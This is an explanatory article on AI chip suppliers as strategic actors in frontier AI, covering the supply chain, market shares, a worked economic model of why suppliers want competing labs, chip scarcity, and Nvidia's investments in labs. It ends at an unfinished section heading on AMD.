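# Chip suppliers as strategic actors with their own stakes in frontier AI

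## Who makes AI chips and how they reach the labs

AI chip suppliers are the few companies that design or make the processors used to train and run artificial intelligence models. Nvidia designed the chips behind about two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI. One company in Taiwan manufactures nearly all advanced AI chips, whoever designs them, and three companies make most of the fast memory that goes into them. The suppliers' customers include frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general AI models.

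Besides selling chips, some suppliers now own shares in the labs, provide financial guarantees for the labs' data centres, build their own models and lobby governments. These activities affect how fast frontier AI advances, how many companies can take part, and whether a chip supplier could, or would, act as a check on dangerous development.

### What an accelerator does

An accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. Nvidia calls its accelerators GPUs (graphics processing units), and Google calls its accelerators TPUs (tensor processing units). An AI model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, and running the model means repeatedly multiplying large tables of these numbers by the input. Each multiplication is simple, and most do not depend on the results of others, so a chip with thousands of simple arithmetic units working at once does the job far faster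 than an ordinary processor, which works through a few complicated instructions at a time.

To train a model, the developer feeds it data, measures how wrong its predictions are, adjusts every parameter slightly and repeats. A very large training run might take about 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs at most about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, so a single H100 would need roughly 1,600 years. A hundred thousand could in theory finish in six days, but in practice they would take a few weeks because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI notes that frontier projects need tens to hundreds of thousands of chips.

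Inference is the use of a finished model. One answer takes very little computation compared with a training run, but a popular service produces billions of answers, and AI agents, which plan and use software tools over many steps, require much more computation. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in August 2026 that an agent probably needs 15 to 100 times as much computing as a person using the model directly (transcript in FactSet, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). This is a seller's estimate of the need for his own product, but there is independent evidence that demand is rising. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimated the world's inference capacity and found that demand for tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply.

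How well a chip runs inference depends on its memory as well as its arithmetic speed. The chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory as it produces each token, so slow memory leaves the arithmetic units idle. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running agents, which takes memory and the links between chips into account, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The need for fast memory is a large part of why memory makers are now important.

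### From the lithography machine to the lab

The AI chip supply chain starts with ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. These machines print circuit patterns with features smaller than a virus onto silicon.

The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly every AI chip, whether Nvidia, Google, Amazon or AMD designed it. Most of its factories, called fabs, are in Taiwan, although it is investing in others in Arizona, Japan and Germany. Chips start as wafers, discs of extremely pure silicon that are typically 300 millimetres across. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes how manufacturers grow the silicon in furnaces, then slice, polish and clean it, because impurities cause defects and defects lower the share of working chips on each wafer. TSMC prints many copies of a circuit on each wafer,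 cuts them apart and later joins the good ones to their memory, a step called advanced packaging. Huawei, which US export controls cut off from TSMC, relies on a separate supply chain. TSMC's stage of production is a chokepoint, meaning that few companies control it and others cannot soon replace them.

High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips that sit right beside the accelerator's arithmetic circuits, so data has only a short way to travel. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of it and ship it to TSMC for packaging. It is the most expensive component of an AI chip. Epoch AI judged it perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025, when a Micron executive described the "most significant disconnect between demand and supply" he had seen in 25 years. The shortage has since got worse for buyers. In August 2026 Nvidia's finance chief,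 Colette Kress, said that memory prices had risen more than the company expected and would rise further in 2027.

Chip designers decide what all these parts will be. They draw up the physical layout of the circuits and send the files to the fab. This work takes a year or longer and, at Nvidia and AMD, involves tens of thousands of employees. Most designers own no factories. Epoch AI estimates that four large designers together spent roughly $53 billion in 2025 on the circuits, packaging, memory and boards of their accelerators, excluding everything else in a data centre.

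An accelerator is of little use by itself, so equipment makers such as Foxconn and Dell mount accelerators in servers with ordinary processors, networking and cooling. Nvidia's main product is now a design for an entire rack, in which 72 GPUs work as one machine. Buyers measure such systems in gigawatts. A gigawatt of compute is the accelerators and other equipment that draw one gigawatt of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Huang put the cost of a data centre at about $60 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia can receive up to $40 billion of that with its newest generation of chips, Vera Rubin, compared with $18 billion for the Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

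Most of this equipment goes to cloud companies. Epoch AI calculated from chip purchase data that the five largest hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Neoclouds are younger companies, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, that mainly rent out accelerators. Nvidia expected the neoclouds it works with to have 8 gigawatts installed by the end of 2026, up from about 3 a year earlier.

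The labs are at the end of the supply chain and mostly rent their chips. Epoch AI estimated that most AI computing capacity probably still goes to other uses, which has let OpenAI and Anthropic expand faster than the total by taking a growing share of it. Once the top labs hold most of the capacity, they can grow only about as fast as suppliers produce chips, and the suppliers' decisions about output will affect the pace of frontier AI more directly than they do now.

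### Four kinds of supplier

These companies want different things, and it helps to separate them by what they sell and to whom.

A merchant supplier sells accelerators to others and runs no large cloud of its own. Nvidia is the main example. "We don't own a cloud ourselves," Kress told investors in August, and called Nvidia a neutral partner to neoclouds and governments. Nvidia wants as many solvent buyers as possible and would prefer that none of them design chips to replace Nvidia's.

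Google is an integrated supplier that designs TPUs, rents them out through its cloud and develops the Gemini models, which compete with those of the labs it supplies. Epoch AI found that Google's TPUs gave it more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025. Google wants a return on chips, cloud and models together, so it has to weigh every TPU it supplies to a rival lab against what its own researchers could do with it. This choice comes up more often now that OpenAI plans to buy TPUs and Oracle plans to rent them out, as Parekh (2026) reported in October in the industry newsletter *AI*.

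Buyers that want their own chip but lack the skills to bring one to production turn to a custom-design partner, chiefly Broadcom, which turns the customer's plans into a chip that a fab can make and delivers the finished product. Broadcom does this for Google's TPUs and has begun shipping OpenAI's first accelerator, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. It wants the largest buyers to move from Nvidia's general-purpose chips to custom ones, and its chief executive, Hock Tan, tells investors that the newest TPU matches or beats Nvidia's Vera Rubin. Broadcom's revenue from AI chips reached $16.7 billion in its third quarter of 2026, more than triple the figure a year earlier, as Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reported. MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* records a contract to deploy 1.3 gigawatts for OpenAI in 2027, part of a planned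 10 gigawatts by 2029, and an agreement that gives Anthropic access to another 5 gigawatts of TPUs from 2027.

Upstream makers, most clearly TSMC, sell to chip designers and seldom deal with labs. TSMC's factories cost billions to build, so it wants steady orders that will keep them full for many years, and it has little reason to care which designer places those orders.

A company can be both a supplier and a buyer of AI chips. Amazon designs its own Trainium accelerators, which compete with Nvidia's GPUs, but it agreed in August 2026 to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028.

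### Nvidia's size and the suppliers' market shares

In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion, about double the $57.0 billion of a year earlier. Data centre products brought in $107.6 billion of this, or 93%. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8%, meaning that it kept about $75 of every $100 in revenue after paying the direct costs of what it sold, mainly TSMC's work, memory and assembly. Operating expenses, including research and administration, took only a further $9.2 billion, and net profit after tax was $65.3 billion.

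Margins of this size are rare among companies that sell physical goods, and they come largely out of AI developers' budgets. Chips and the computing time to run them account for 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI had breakdowns. Buyers keep paying because computation keeps getting cheaper. The H100 cost $34,000 at its release in 2022, six times as much as Nvidia's 2016 flagship, but it did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. In August Kress forecast that Nvidia's margin would fall to between 71% and 72% in the following winter quarter because of memory prices, and recover only slightly after Nvidia raised its own prices. For now, three memory makers have enough bargaining power to take a little of Nvidia's profit, and Nvidia has enough to pass part of the added cost on to its customers.

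Estimates of market share need a common unit, since one chip may do many times the work of another. Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent, which is the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second divided by the H100's figure. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. The unit is based on specifications, and real performance can differ. Chip companies rarely publish unit sales, so the estimates are based on revenue, analysts' reports and press coverage. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. The database is most reliable for Nvidia and least reliable for Amazon.

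Nvidia accounted for over 66% of the computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, but only about half of the roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by then. Google came second, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei had smaller but growing shares. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) put Nvidia's share at about three-fifths in November 2026. Epoch AI's older estimates, for the third quarter of 2024, give a rough sense of how the other companies compare. As shares of newly shipped capacity, they work out to 61% for Nvidia, 13% for Google, 12% for AMD, 10% for Amazon and 3% for Huawei.

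Google has gained share since. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. That is eleven times the TPU capacity shipped in the same quarter of 2024. The capacity of all AI chips sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year, or a little over sixfold in two years, according to his *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If both estimates hold, TPUs now make up more than a fifth of new capacity. Nvidia is still far ahead, but Google has begun to sell TPUs to outside buyers as well as rent them out.

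Kress has been Nvidia's interim chief executive since 12 November 2026, when the company announced that Huang had resigned and that the board would look for a permanent successor. In December Nvidia was still investigating whether an affair of Huang's had violated US law or company policy, according to CBS News' *Nvidia delays SEC quarterly report* (2026). The October figures come from Nvidia's earnings release. On 4 December the company told its regulator that it could not file the full quarterly report on time because of material weaknesses in its internal controls, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Delays 10-Q Filing After Disclosing Material Control Weaknesses* (2026).

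A supplier with this much profit and this many dependent customers can influence frontier AI in several ways. It can fund the labs. By August 2026, Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in them and had promised financial backing for some of the data centres they need. It can also choose which customers get chips first when supply is short, as Nvidia expects it to be until at least January 2028. It can release its own models, as Nvidia does with its Nemotron family, and lobby governments over export rules and AI law. It may also be able to control how buyers use its chips after the sale, through contracts or features of the chips themselves.

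## What a chip supplier gains from more AI and more AI labs

Chip suppliers mostly sell to cloud companies and AI labs rather than to the people who use AI. Their revenue therefore depends on how many AI services people buy and what the labs charge for them. Unlike a small parts supplier, Nvidia is large enough to change its customers' industry, and textbook economics implies fairly clearly that it should want growing use of AI, low prices for AI services and several competing labs. The chip shortage and the size of Nvidia's biggest customers complicate that conclusion.

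### Chips and models as complements

AI models and accelerators are complements, so when one gets better or cheaper, demand for the other rises, just as cheap printers raise demand for ink. A chip supplier therefore gains from good models no matter who makes them. In August an analyst asked Huang whether free models might hurt the labs that buy so many of Nvidia's chips. Huang replied that the company was "delighted by any model succeeding", according to the FactSet transcript. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are free, so their users have more left to spend on computing. Land, buildings and electricity are also complements. Nvidia produces none of them, but it works with power companies and property developers because its customers need all three to use its chips.

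Investment in AI companies also quickly becomes demand for chips. Kress said that venture capital funding for AI passed $400 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $265 billion in all of 2025, and that AI companies spend about 70% of such funding on computing. If she is right, six months of funding paid for about $280 billion of computing, although cloud providers, power companies and Nvidia's competitors receive part of that.

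Nvidia's high margins give it an unusually strong reason to help its customers grow. At a gross margin of 75%, it keeps 75 cents of each extra dollar of sales before overheads. It therefore recovers a dollar spent on enlarging the AI industry once that dollar generates $1.33 in extra sales, whereas a server assembler with a 10% margin would need $10.

### Why a supplier wants labs to compete

A simple example shows why the number of labs matters as well as the total demand for AI. Suppose people buy Q = 100 − p units of an AI service at price p, and each unit requires one chip. One supplier makes chips at no cost and sells them at price w. A single lab sells the service, and chips are its only cost.

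The lab earns (p − w)(100 − p). It earns the most by charging p = (100 + w)/2 and selling (100 − w)/2 units. The supplier can work this out in advance, so it sets w at 50, which maximizes its own earnings of w(100 − w)/2. The lab then pays 50 for each chip, charges users 75 and sells 25 units. The supplier earns 50 × 25 = 1,250 and the lab earns 25 × 25 = 625.

Now suppose that many identical labs compete until none can charge more than it pays for chips. Users pay w, and the supplier earns w(100 − w), which is again greatest when w is 50. The labs now sell 50 units, and the supplier earns 2,500. Its profit has doubled at the same chip price because the labs no longer add their own mark-up.

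Economists call the problem with the lone lab double marginalisation, and Joseph Spengler gave the classic account of it in 1950. When the lab raises its price, it loses some sales and ignores the profit the supplier loses on them. The two companies together earn 1,875 and users pay 75, whereas a single company owning both stages would earn 2,500 and charge 50.

Real AI markets lie between one lab and unlimited competition, so the table extends the example to a few labs, each of which decides how much to sell while taking the others' output as given. With n labs, the supplier still charges 50 and sells 50n/(n + 1) chips. The last two columns show what happens if the supplier can make only 25 chips.

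| Number of labs | Chips sold | Supplier's profit | Chip price if supply is 25 | Supplier's profit if supply is 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1,250 | 50 | 1,250 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 1,667 | 62.5 | 1,563 |
| 3 | 37.5 | 1,875 | 66.7 | 1,667 |
| 5 | 41.7 | 2,083 | 70 | 1,750 |
| 10 | 45.5 | 2,273 | 72.5 | 1,813 |
| Unlimited | 50 | 2,500 | 75 | 1,875 |

Without the supply limit, going from one lab to three gives the supplier half of everything it could gain from competition. Going beyond ten adds little. On this reasoning, a supplier should care a great deal about whether one lab comes to dominate, but hardly at all about whether there are ten labs or twenty.

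The example leaves out the cost of training. Each of n labs earns (50/(n + 1))², which is 625 for one lab, 100 for each of four and 69 for each of five. If a competitive model costs 100 to train, the market can support at most four labs, and a supplier that wants a fifth has to help pay for it. Training also adds to chip sales directly, since five labs might train five frontier models where a lone lab would train one. The supplier earns revenue from all of this duplicated training, even though some of it is wasteful for society.

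Contracts can remove much of the double mark-up. A supplier could offer a lone lab 50 chips for one lump sum, after which the lab would have no reason to limit its output. Large chip deals tend to set quantities as well as prices, as in Amazon's agreement to install 2 million Nvidia GPUs. A supplier that owns shares in a lab also gets back part of the lab's mark-up. The example therefore probably overstates how many sales Nvidia would lose if one lab dominated. Nvidia would still have to bargain with that lab over how to divide the profit, and a buyer with no competitors is in a strong position.

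### What changes when chips are scarce

Nvidia currently cannot make as many chips as its customers want. In August, customers' forecasts suggested that its sales could double in fiscal 2028 (February 2027 to January 2028), but Nvidia had secured only enough supply to grow about 70%. It has since raised its growth forecast to about 75% (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*).

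Suppose the supplier in the example can make only 25 chips. Competing labs bid the price of a chip up to 75, the price at which users want exactly 25 units, and the supplier earns 1,875. With a lone lab, the supplier still earns 1,250, because that lab would buy only 25 chips at the supplier's best price even if more were available. Competition is now worth 625 to the supplier, half as much as before, and all of that gain is profit the lone lab would have kept. Users get 25 units at a price of 75 either way, so competition no longer increases the amount of AI.

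While chips are short, a supplier that helps another lab enter the market mostly changes who uses the chips. It can also affect the total amount of AI later if the added demand persuades the supplier to order more capacity. Nvidia's commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, according to its July accounts and secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

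Nvidia seems to charge less than the shortage would allow. In the example, the price rises until nobody is waiting for chips, whereas Nvidia expects unfilled demand for more than a year. Huang told investors he had heard that buyers now recoup their investment in less than a year. This claim is secondhand and comes from a seller, but if it is even roughly right, buyers keep a large part of the gain from scarcity. One plausible reason for the restraint is that very high prices would push customers towards other chips. Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that even Nvidia's price rise for fiscal 2028 is a response to rising costs.

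Part of the gain goes to whoever makes the scarcest component. If the example with competing labs and no supply limit also included a monopoly memory maker, that company would charge 50 for the memory in each chip, the chip designer would add 25, and sales would fall to 25. The memory maker would earn 1,250, and the designer's profit would drop from 2,500 to 625. A chip designer therefore wants competition among its suppliers as much as among its customers. Nvidia has three memory makers to choose from and long-term agreements with its suppliers, and it expects to lose a few points of gross margin, which is a small loss compared with the designer's in the example.

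### Revenue per gigawatt

Electricity can also limit a supplier's sales. If customers can connect only so many gigawatts, its revenue is that number multiplied by its sales per gigawatt. Nvidia estimates its potential equipment sales per gigawatt at about $18 billion for the Hopper generation, $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments come to roughly 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment, which would be worth $300 billion to $480 billion at the Blackwell and Vera Rubin rates. One lab's growth can therefore be worth several quarters of Nvidia's total revenue.

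The rise from $18 billion to $40 billion partly reflects a wider range of products, because the Vera Rubin figure also covers Nvidia's ordinary processors, several kinds of networking and a separate chip for very fast inference. Huang said that the whole cost of a gigawatt had doubled from about $30 billion five years earlier, so other suppliers' revenue per gigawatt has probably risen as well. Nvidia's estimates also vary. VectorShift's *2026 q3 summary* of a call in November 2025 gives $20 billion to $25 billion for Hopper and about $30 billion for Blackwell. The increase from Blackwell to Vera Rubin is a third using that older Blackwell figure, or 60% using the August one.

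Customers accept a higher bill per gigawatt because they get far more computing for it. Nvidia claims that Vera Rubin produces 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the last Blackwell systems, which is probably a best case. If that figure held for all uses, Nvidia would receive about one-nineteenth as much revenue for each token its systems can produce, and AI use would have to grow about nineteenfold for Nvidia's revenue to stay level. A supplier that improves its product this quickly needs demand for AI to grow very fast, which gives it another reason to want its customers to succeed.

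### Large buyers and their own chips

Buyers have more bargaining power when they are fewer and larger. In its quarterly report (Form 10-Q) for the three months to 26 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) disclosed that one direct customer accounted for 16% of revenue. A year earlier, two customers had accounted for 23% and 16%, so by this measure Nvidia has become less dependent on its largest buyers. The half-year figures show more concentration, with three customers at 16%, 15% and 13%. US accounting rules require companies to disclose every customer that provides at least 10% of revenue, so at least two of those three must have bought much more in the first quarter than in the second. Five direct customers accounted for 70% of the money owed to Nvidia at the end of July.

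These percentages do not show how many companies ultimately use the chips, because Nvidia's direct customers include distributors and server manufacturers, and one manufacturer may build for several clouds. The split by type of customer is more helpful. Hyperscalers bought $48.7 billion of the $89.0 billion of data centre products that Nvidia sold in the quarter, or 55%, down from 59% a year earlier. In the following quarter they bought $60.1 billion, while sales to all other data centre customers almost tripled from a year earlier to $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer. Hyperscalers use more of the chips than these figures show, because they also rent capacity from neoclouds.

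A customer that provided 16% of Nvidia's revenue in the July quarter spent about $15.4 billion. At Nvidia's gross margin, roughly $11.5 billion of that was gross profit. Nvidia spent $7.1 billion on research and development that quarter. If the customer is a cloud company or a lab, rather than an assembler buying for others, it could fund an ambitious chip programme with what it would save on Nvidia's chips. A start-up that spends $50 million a year on computing would save too little to do the same.

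OpenAI and Anthropic are both designing chips. In August, Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya asked Huang how Nvidia reconciled this with its investments in the labs. Huang answered that custom chips mostly do inference for a single cloud or service, whereas Nvidia's can run every stage of AI development in any cloud, and that he was certain the labs would remain customers for a long time. His argument applies well to a company that rents computing in many places and does not know what it will need in three years. It is weaker for a lab that serves a few very popular models, since a chip that does one job cheaply may be enough for much of its work. Labs that use both kinds can also cite their own chip when negotiating the price of Nvidia's.

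Nvidia's payment terms suggest that neither it nor its customers have the stronger bargaining position in every deal. Nvidia lets some customers with strong credit ratings pay for large purchases 90 days to a year after delivery. But customers paid it $15.6 billion in advance in the first half of its fiscal year, more than twice as much as a year earlier.

This gives Nvidia another reason, besides double mark-ups, to want many customers: most of them are too small to design their own chips. Kress described the market outside the hyperscalers as "customers with no interest in designing their own custom silicon", and expects it to provide about half of data centre sales.

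### Why a monopolist might leave its customers alone

A company with such power over chips would gain nothing by also controlling the labs, according to a well-known argument that economists at the University of Chicago developed in the middle of the twentieth century. There is only one monopoly profit to take, and the supplier can take it through the price of chips. In the example, the most that anyone can earn from users is 2,500, by selling 50 units at 50, and a supplier to competing labs already earns all of it. If it bought every lab, or favoured one over the rest, it could not earn more, and it might earn less by driving out efficient labs.

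If a single lab dominates, the supplier gains from intervening, but so do users. If the supplier merged with the lab, the price of the service would fall from 75 to 50 and its use would double.

The argument depends on strict conditions, and AI chips do not meet all of them. One condition is that labs have no good substitute for the supplier's chips. If labs could get an equivalent chip elsewhere for 30, the supplier could charge no more than 30, and even with competing labs it would sell 70 chips and earn 2,100. To recover the missing 400, it would have to make switching harder, for instance through exclusive contracts. Google's TPUs and the labs' own designs are substitutes, though imperfect ones, so this case fits AI chips well.

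The exception that fits best is that a supplier may accept a lower profit now to protect its position later. New chips need large early customers to cover design costs and to get software written for them, and the labs are the most valuable early customers. A supplier that ties a lab to its products also deprives a rival chip of that lab's orders. The single-profit argument does not cover this case because it assumes that the chip monopoly is permanent.

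Another exception arises when a supplier charges less than customers would pay. The textbook case is a regulated monopoly that cannot legally raise its price and so looks for profit in a neighbouring market. No regulator sets Nvidia's prices, but if Nvidia chooses to hold them down during the shortage, it can collect some of the difference in other ways, such as promises of future purchases or a chance to invest on good terms. This reason to get involved with customers should fade as supply catches up with demand.

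Chip suppliers face what economists call a commitment problem. A lab will pay more for chips if its rivals cannot get as many, but once it has paid, the supplier is tempted to sell more to the rivals. Labs expect this and offer less. A supplier can escape the problem by owning a lab or dealing exclusively with one. The temptation is weak while the supplier has no spare chips to sell, but it would return if chips became plentiful.

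### Different suppliers, different interests

Nvidia comes closest to the supplier in the example. AMD is also a merchant supplier and benefits from growth in AI, but as a smaller company it has less to fear from powerful buyers. A large lab needs a credible second source to bargain with Nvidia, and AMD can be that source.

Broadcom, which helps large buyers develop custom chips, has more to gain from concentration among AI labs. A custom chip repays its design cost only if the buyer needs a great many, so five giant labs are better customers for Broadcom than fifty medium-sized ones. TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips, so it is a supplier to Nvidia as Nvidia is to the labs. Nvidia's mark-up raises the price of accelerators and, when manufacturing capacity is plentiful, reduces the number of wafers TSMC can sell. TSMC should therefore welcome competition to Nvidia from Google, AMD and Broadcom.

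Integrated suppliers have the weakest interest in a competitive market for models. In the example, a company that owned both the only chip supplier and the only lab would earn the full 2,500 without any other labs. An outside lab that rents Google's TPUs may reach users whom Gemini would not, but it also takes some of Gemini's customers. Google might therefore be tempted to supply that lab on worse terms, a practice economists call foreclosure.

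Nearly all of these companies would lose from a slowdown in AI, but by very different amounts. A small fall in demand might hardly affect Nvidia at first. If customers want to double their purchases and Nvidia can increase supply by only 70%, they could cut their planned purchases by 15% before Nvidia sold fewer chips. The actual margin may be smaller, because buyers in a shortage often order more than they need.

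A longer slowdown would hurt suppliers more than labs or clouds, because suppliers earn most of their money when customers add capacity. For example, a cloud with 10 gigawatts of chips that last five years has to buy at least 10 gigawatts to double its capacity in a year. If it stops growing, it needs only about 2 gigawatts a year for replacements, so its orders fall by 80% even though its users notice no change. For the same reason, ASML, whose machines equip new factories, is more exposed than TSMC, which can keep existing factories busy as long as chip output holds steady. Memory prices would probably fall quickly, since the shortage raised them.

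Nvidia would suffer more than most. Nearly all its revenue comes from data centre products, and it has promised to buy $390 billion of supplies because it expects to grow, although it can cancel or reschedule some of those orders. Google would lose cloud and model revenue but could still rent out its TPUs or use them in its search and advertising businesses. It might gain ground on rivals that depend on outside investors. Rules that limited only the training of the most capable models would cost every supplier less, because customers would still order chips to run existing models. When asked in August about artificial general intelligence and AI that improves itself, Huang called such milestones "kind of senseless at this point". He said that what mattered for the industry was that AI did useful work at a profit and that more computing would bring more profit.

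## Shares in AI labs

On 26 July 2026 Nvidia owned $99 billion of shares in other companies, many of them its customers. *Nvidia equity investments hit $99bn in two years* (Dina, 2026) compares this with about $7 billion a year earlier and $2.2 billion the year before that. A supplier that owns part of a lab profits from the lab's success as well as from its chip orders, so it may treat the lab differently. How differently depends on the size of the stake, the rights that come with it and what the supplier would lose by upsetting its other customers.

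### What Nvidia owns

In its July accounts, Nvidia reported $47.7 billion of shares in listed companies, $47.9 billion in private companies and $3.3 billion in equity-method investments. Under the equity method, an investor with significant influence over a company records its share of that company's profit or loss as its own.

The table shows two lines of Nvidia's balance sheet through 2026. They leave out about $5 billion of listed shares that Nvidia has agreed not to sell before the end of 2027 and records among its other assets. The April figures come from the previous quarter's accounts, published in the spring (Nvidia, 2026), and the October figures come from Webindia123's *NVIDIA's investments in other companies surge to USD 109.7 billion, revenue doubles* (2026).

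| Date in 2026 | Listed shares ($ billion) | Private and equity-method holdings ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January | 12.9 | 22.3 | 35.1 |
| 26 April | 30.2 | 43.4 | 73.6 |
| 26 July | 42.8 | 51.2 | 93.9 |
| 25 October | 44.2 | 65.5 | 109.7 |

If Nvidia still held the $5 billion of restricted shares in October, its total was about $115 billion. Nvidia has delayed the full quarterly report that would confirm this.

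Nvidia's shareholdings have grown more through purchases than through rising prices. In the six months to July, it bought $42.4 billion of shares, sold $7.2 billion and made $23.7 billion in gains, which together account for almost all of the increase from January. It bought nearly $16 billion more in the October quarter. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*, noted that Nvidia's purchases over the nine months were almost 12 times those of a year earlier and close to the $61.2 billion it spent buying back its own shares. The purchases equalled roughly a fifth of its revenue for the period, which was about $294 billion.

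Much of Nvidia's portfolio has little to do with AI labs. Dina reports that its largest listed holding on 30 June was a $30 billion stake in Intel, which it had bought for $5 billion. Its stake in SpaceX was worth $21 billion, and its stakes in CoreWeave, Nokia and two other companies were worth $2 billion to $5 billion each. These six holdings came to at least $59 billion, but less than four weeks later Nvidia valued all its listed shares at $47.7 billion. Either share prices must have dropped sharply or Nvidia must have sold some of its holdings. Nvidia has also promised at least $6.5 billion since March to companies that make optical parts, which carry data between chips as light.

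Private shares have no daily price. Nvidia records them at what it paid and changes their value when it sees evidence of a new price, such as a funding round in which the company that issued them sells similar shares for more. A lab's successful funding round can therefore increase Nvidia's reported profit before Nvidia sells any of its shares. Gains on shares made up 17% of Nvidia's pre-tax profit in the first half of the fiscal year. In the October quarter, these gains fell to $1.8 billion, after a $1 billion loss on private holdings.

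Kress said Nvidia had put nearly $50 billion into frontier labs, which is hard to reconcile with its accounts unless the figure includes money promised but not yet paid. The private shares Nvidia held in July had cost about $39 billion, and shares that had moved to public markets during the half-year accounted for at most another $13 billion. If Nvidia had already paid the full $50 billion, labs would have received almost all of this money, leaving very little for its many other private investments. In July Nvidia also had $25 billion of outstanding commitments to buy shares in private businesses, including labs and companies that finance data centres. It expected to pay $18 billion of this by January 2027, if the conditions in each deal were met.

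### OpenAI: from $100 billion to $30 billion

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI signed a nonbinding letter of intent. OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages as each gigawatt came into use. Nvidia listed the partnership among its highlights for that quarter, but the companies never signed a contract for the full investment.

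Spread evenly, the plan came to $10 billion per gigawatt, a quarter of the $40 billion that Nvidia can receive for a gigawatt of Vera Rubin equipment. Nvidia would have received OpenAI shares in return, so if the shares were worth what Nvidia paid, the investment would not have amounted to a discount on the equipment. OpenAI would have gained a reliable buyer for its shares when it most needed cash. It would also have had a reason to choose Nvidia, because a gigawatt of another company's chips would have brought no investment.

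Nvidia made a simpler deal in February 2026, when it agreed to buy $30 billion of OpenAI shares as part of a $110 billion funding round. The round valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money, so $30 billion bought about 3.6% of the company. OpenAI also announced that it would use 5 gigawatts of Vera Rubin capacity, 3 for inference and 2 for training, but Nvidia's investment did not depend on OpenAI reaching that amount. In March, Huang said the full $100 billion investment was unlikely because OpenAI was preparing to list its shares.

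The February deal was smaller and gave Nvidia less control over what OpenAI buys. OpenAI can spend the money on salaries, electricity or another company's chips. It has ordered accelerators from AMD and Broadcom.

### Anthropic, SpaceX and smaller labs

Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, alongside up to $5 billion from Microsoft. Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) reports that in return, Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure cloud and to work with Nvidia on future chips and on making its models run well on them. Anthropic also planned to use up to a gigawatt of Nvidia systems at first. Press reports at the time valued Anthropic at about $350 billion, which would make a $10 billion stake just under 3%. Google and Amazon, whose chips Anthropic also uses, own shares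 in it too.

The engineering work may matter more to Nvidia than its share of the profits. Anthropic had relied heavily on Google's and Amazon's chips, and adapting its software to Nvidia's chips makes it easier to move work to them. This helps Nvidia win orders, but it also makes Anthropic less dependent on any one supplier.

Fortune, citing the data company PitchBook, also lists an earlier Nvidia investment of $6.6 billion in OpenAI and one of $6 billion in xAI, the lab founded by Elon Musk. Both figures are probably the totals for whole funding rounds in late 2024, in which Nvidia was one of many investors. Nvidia spent only $4.95 billion on shares of every kind in the nine months to October 2025, and all its private holdings were worth $3.8 billion in July 2025.

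Nvidia's stake in SpaceX comes at least partly from its stake in xAI, which SpaceX acquired in February 2026 in exchange for its own shares. SpaceX later listed on the stock market. In the July quarter, Nvidia reclassified $12.3 billion of private holdings, mainly because the shares had begun to trade publicly, and SpaceX probably accounts for most of that amount. SpaceX also launches rockets and sells satellite internet, so the value of this stake depends on much more than AI.

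If Nvidia pays for its OpenAI and Anthropic shares in full, these two labs will have received about $40 billion of the nearly $50 billion that Kress mentioned, with the rest going to SpaceX and all the smaller labs. The smaller labs include the French lab Mistral. Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) lists Mistral with OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers whose spending drives Nvidia's growth. A supplier that mainly wanted more competitors at the frontier would presumably spend more on labs that struggle to raise money. Nvidia has mostly bought into labs that other investors were already eager to fund, which suggests it wanted a good return and secure orders at least as much as a wider choice of customers.

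### AMD pays for orders with its own shares

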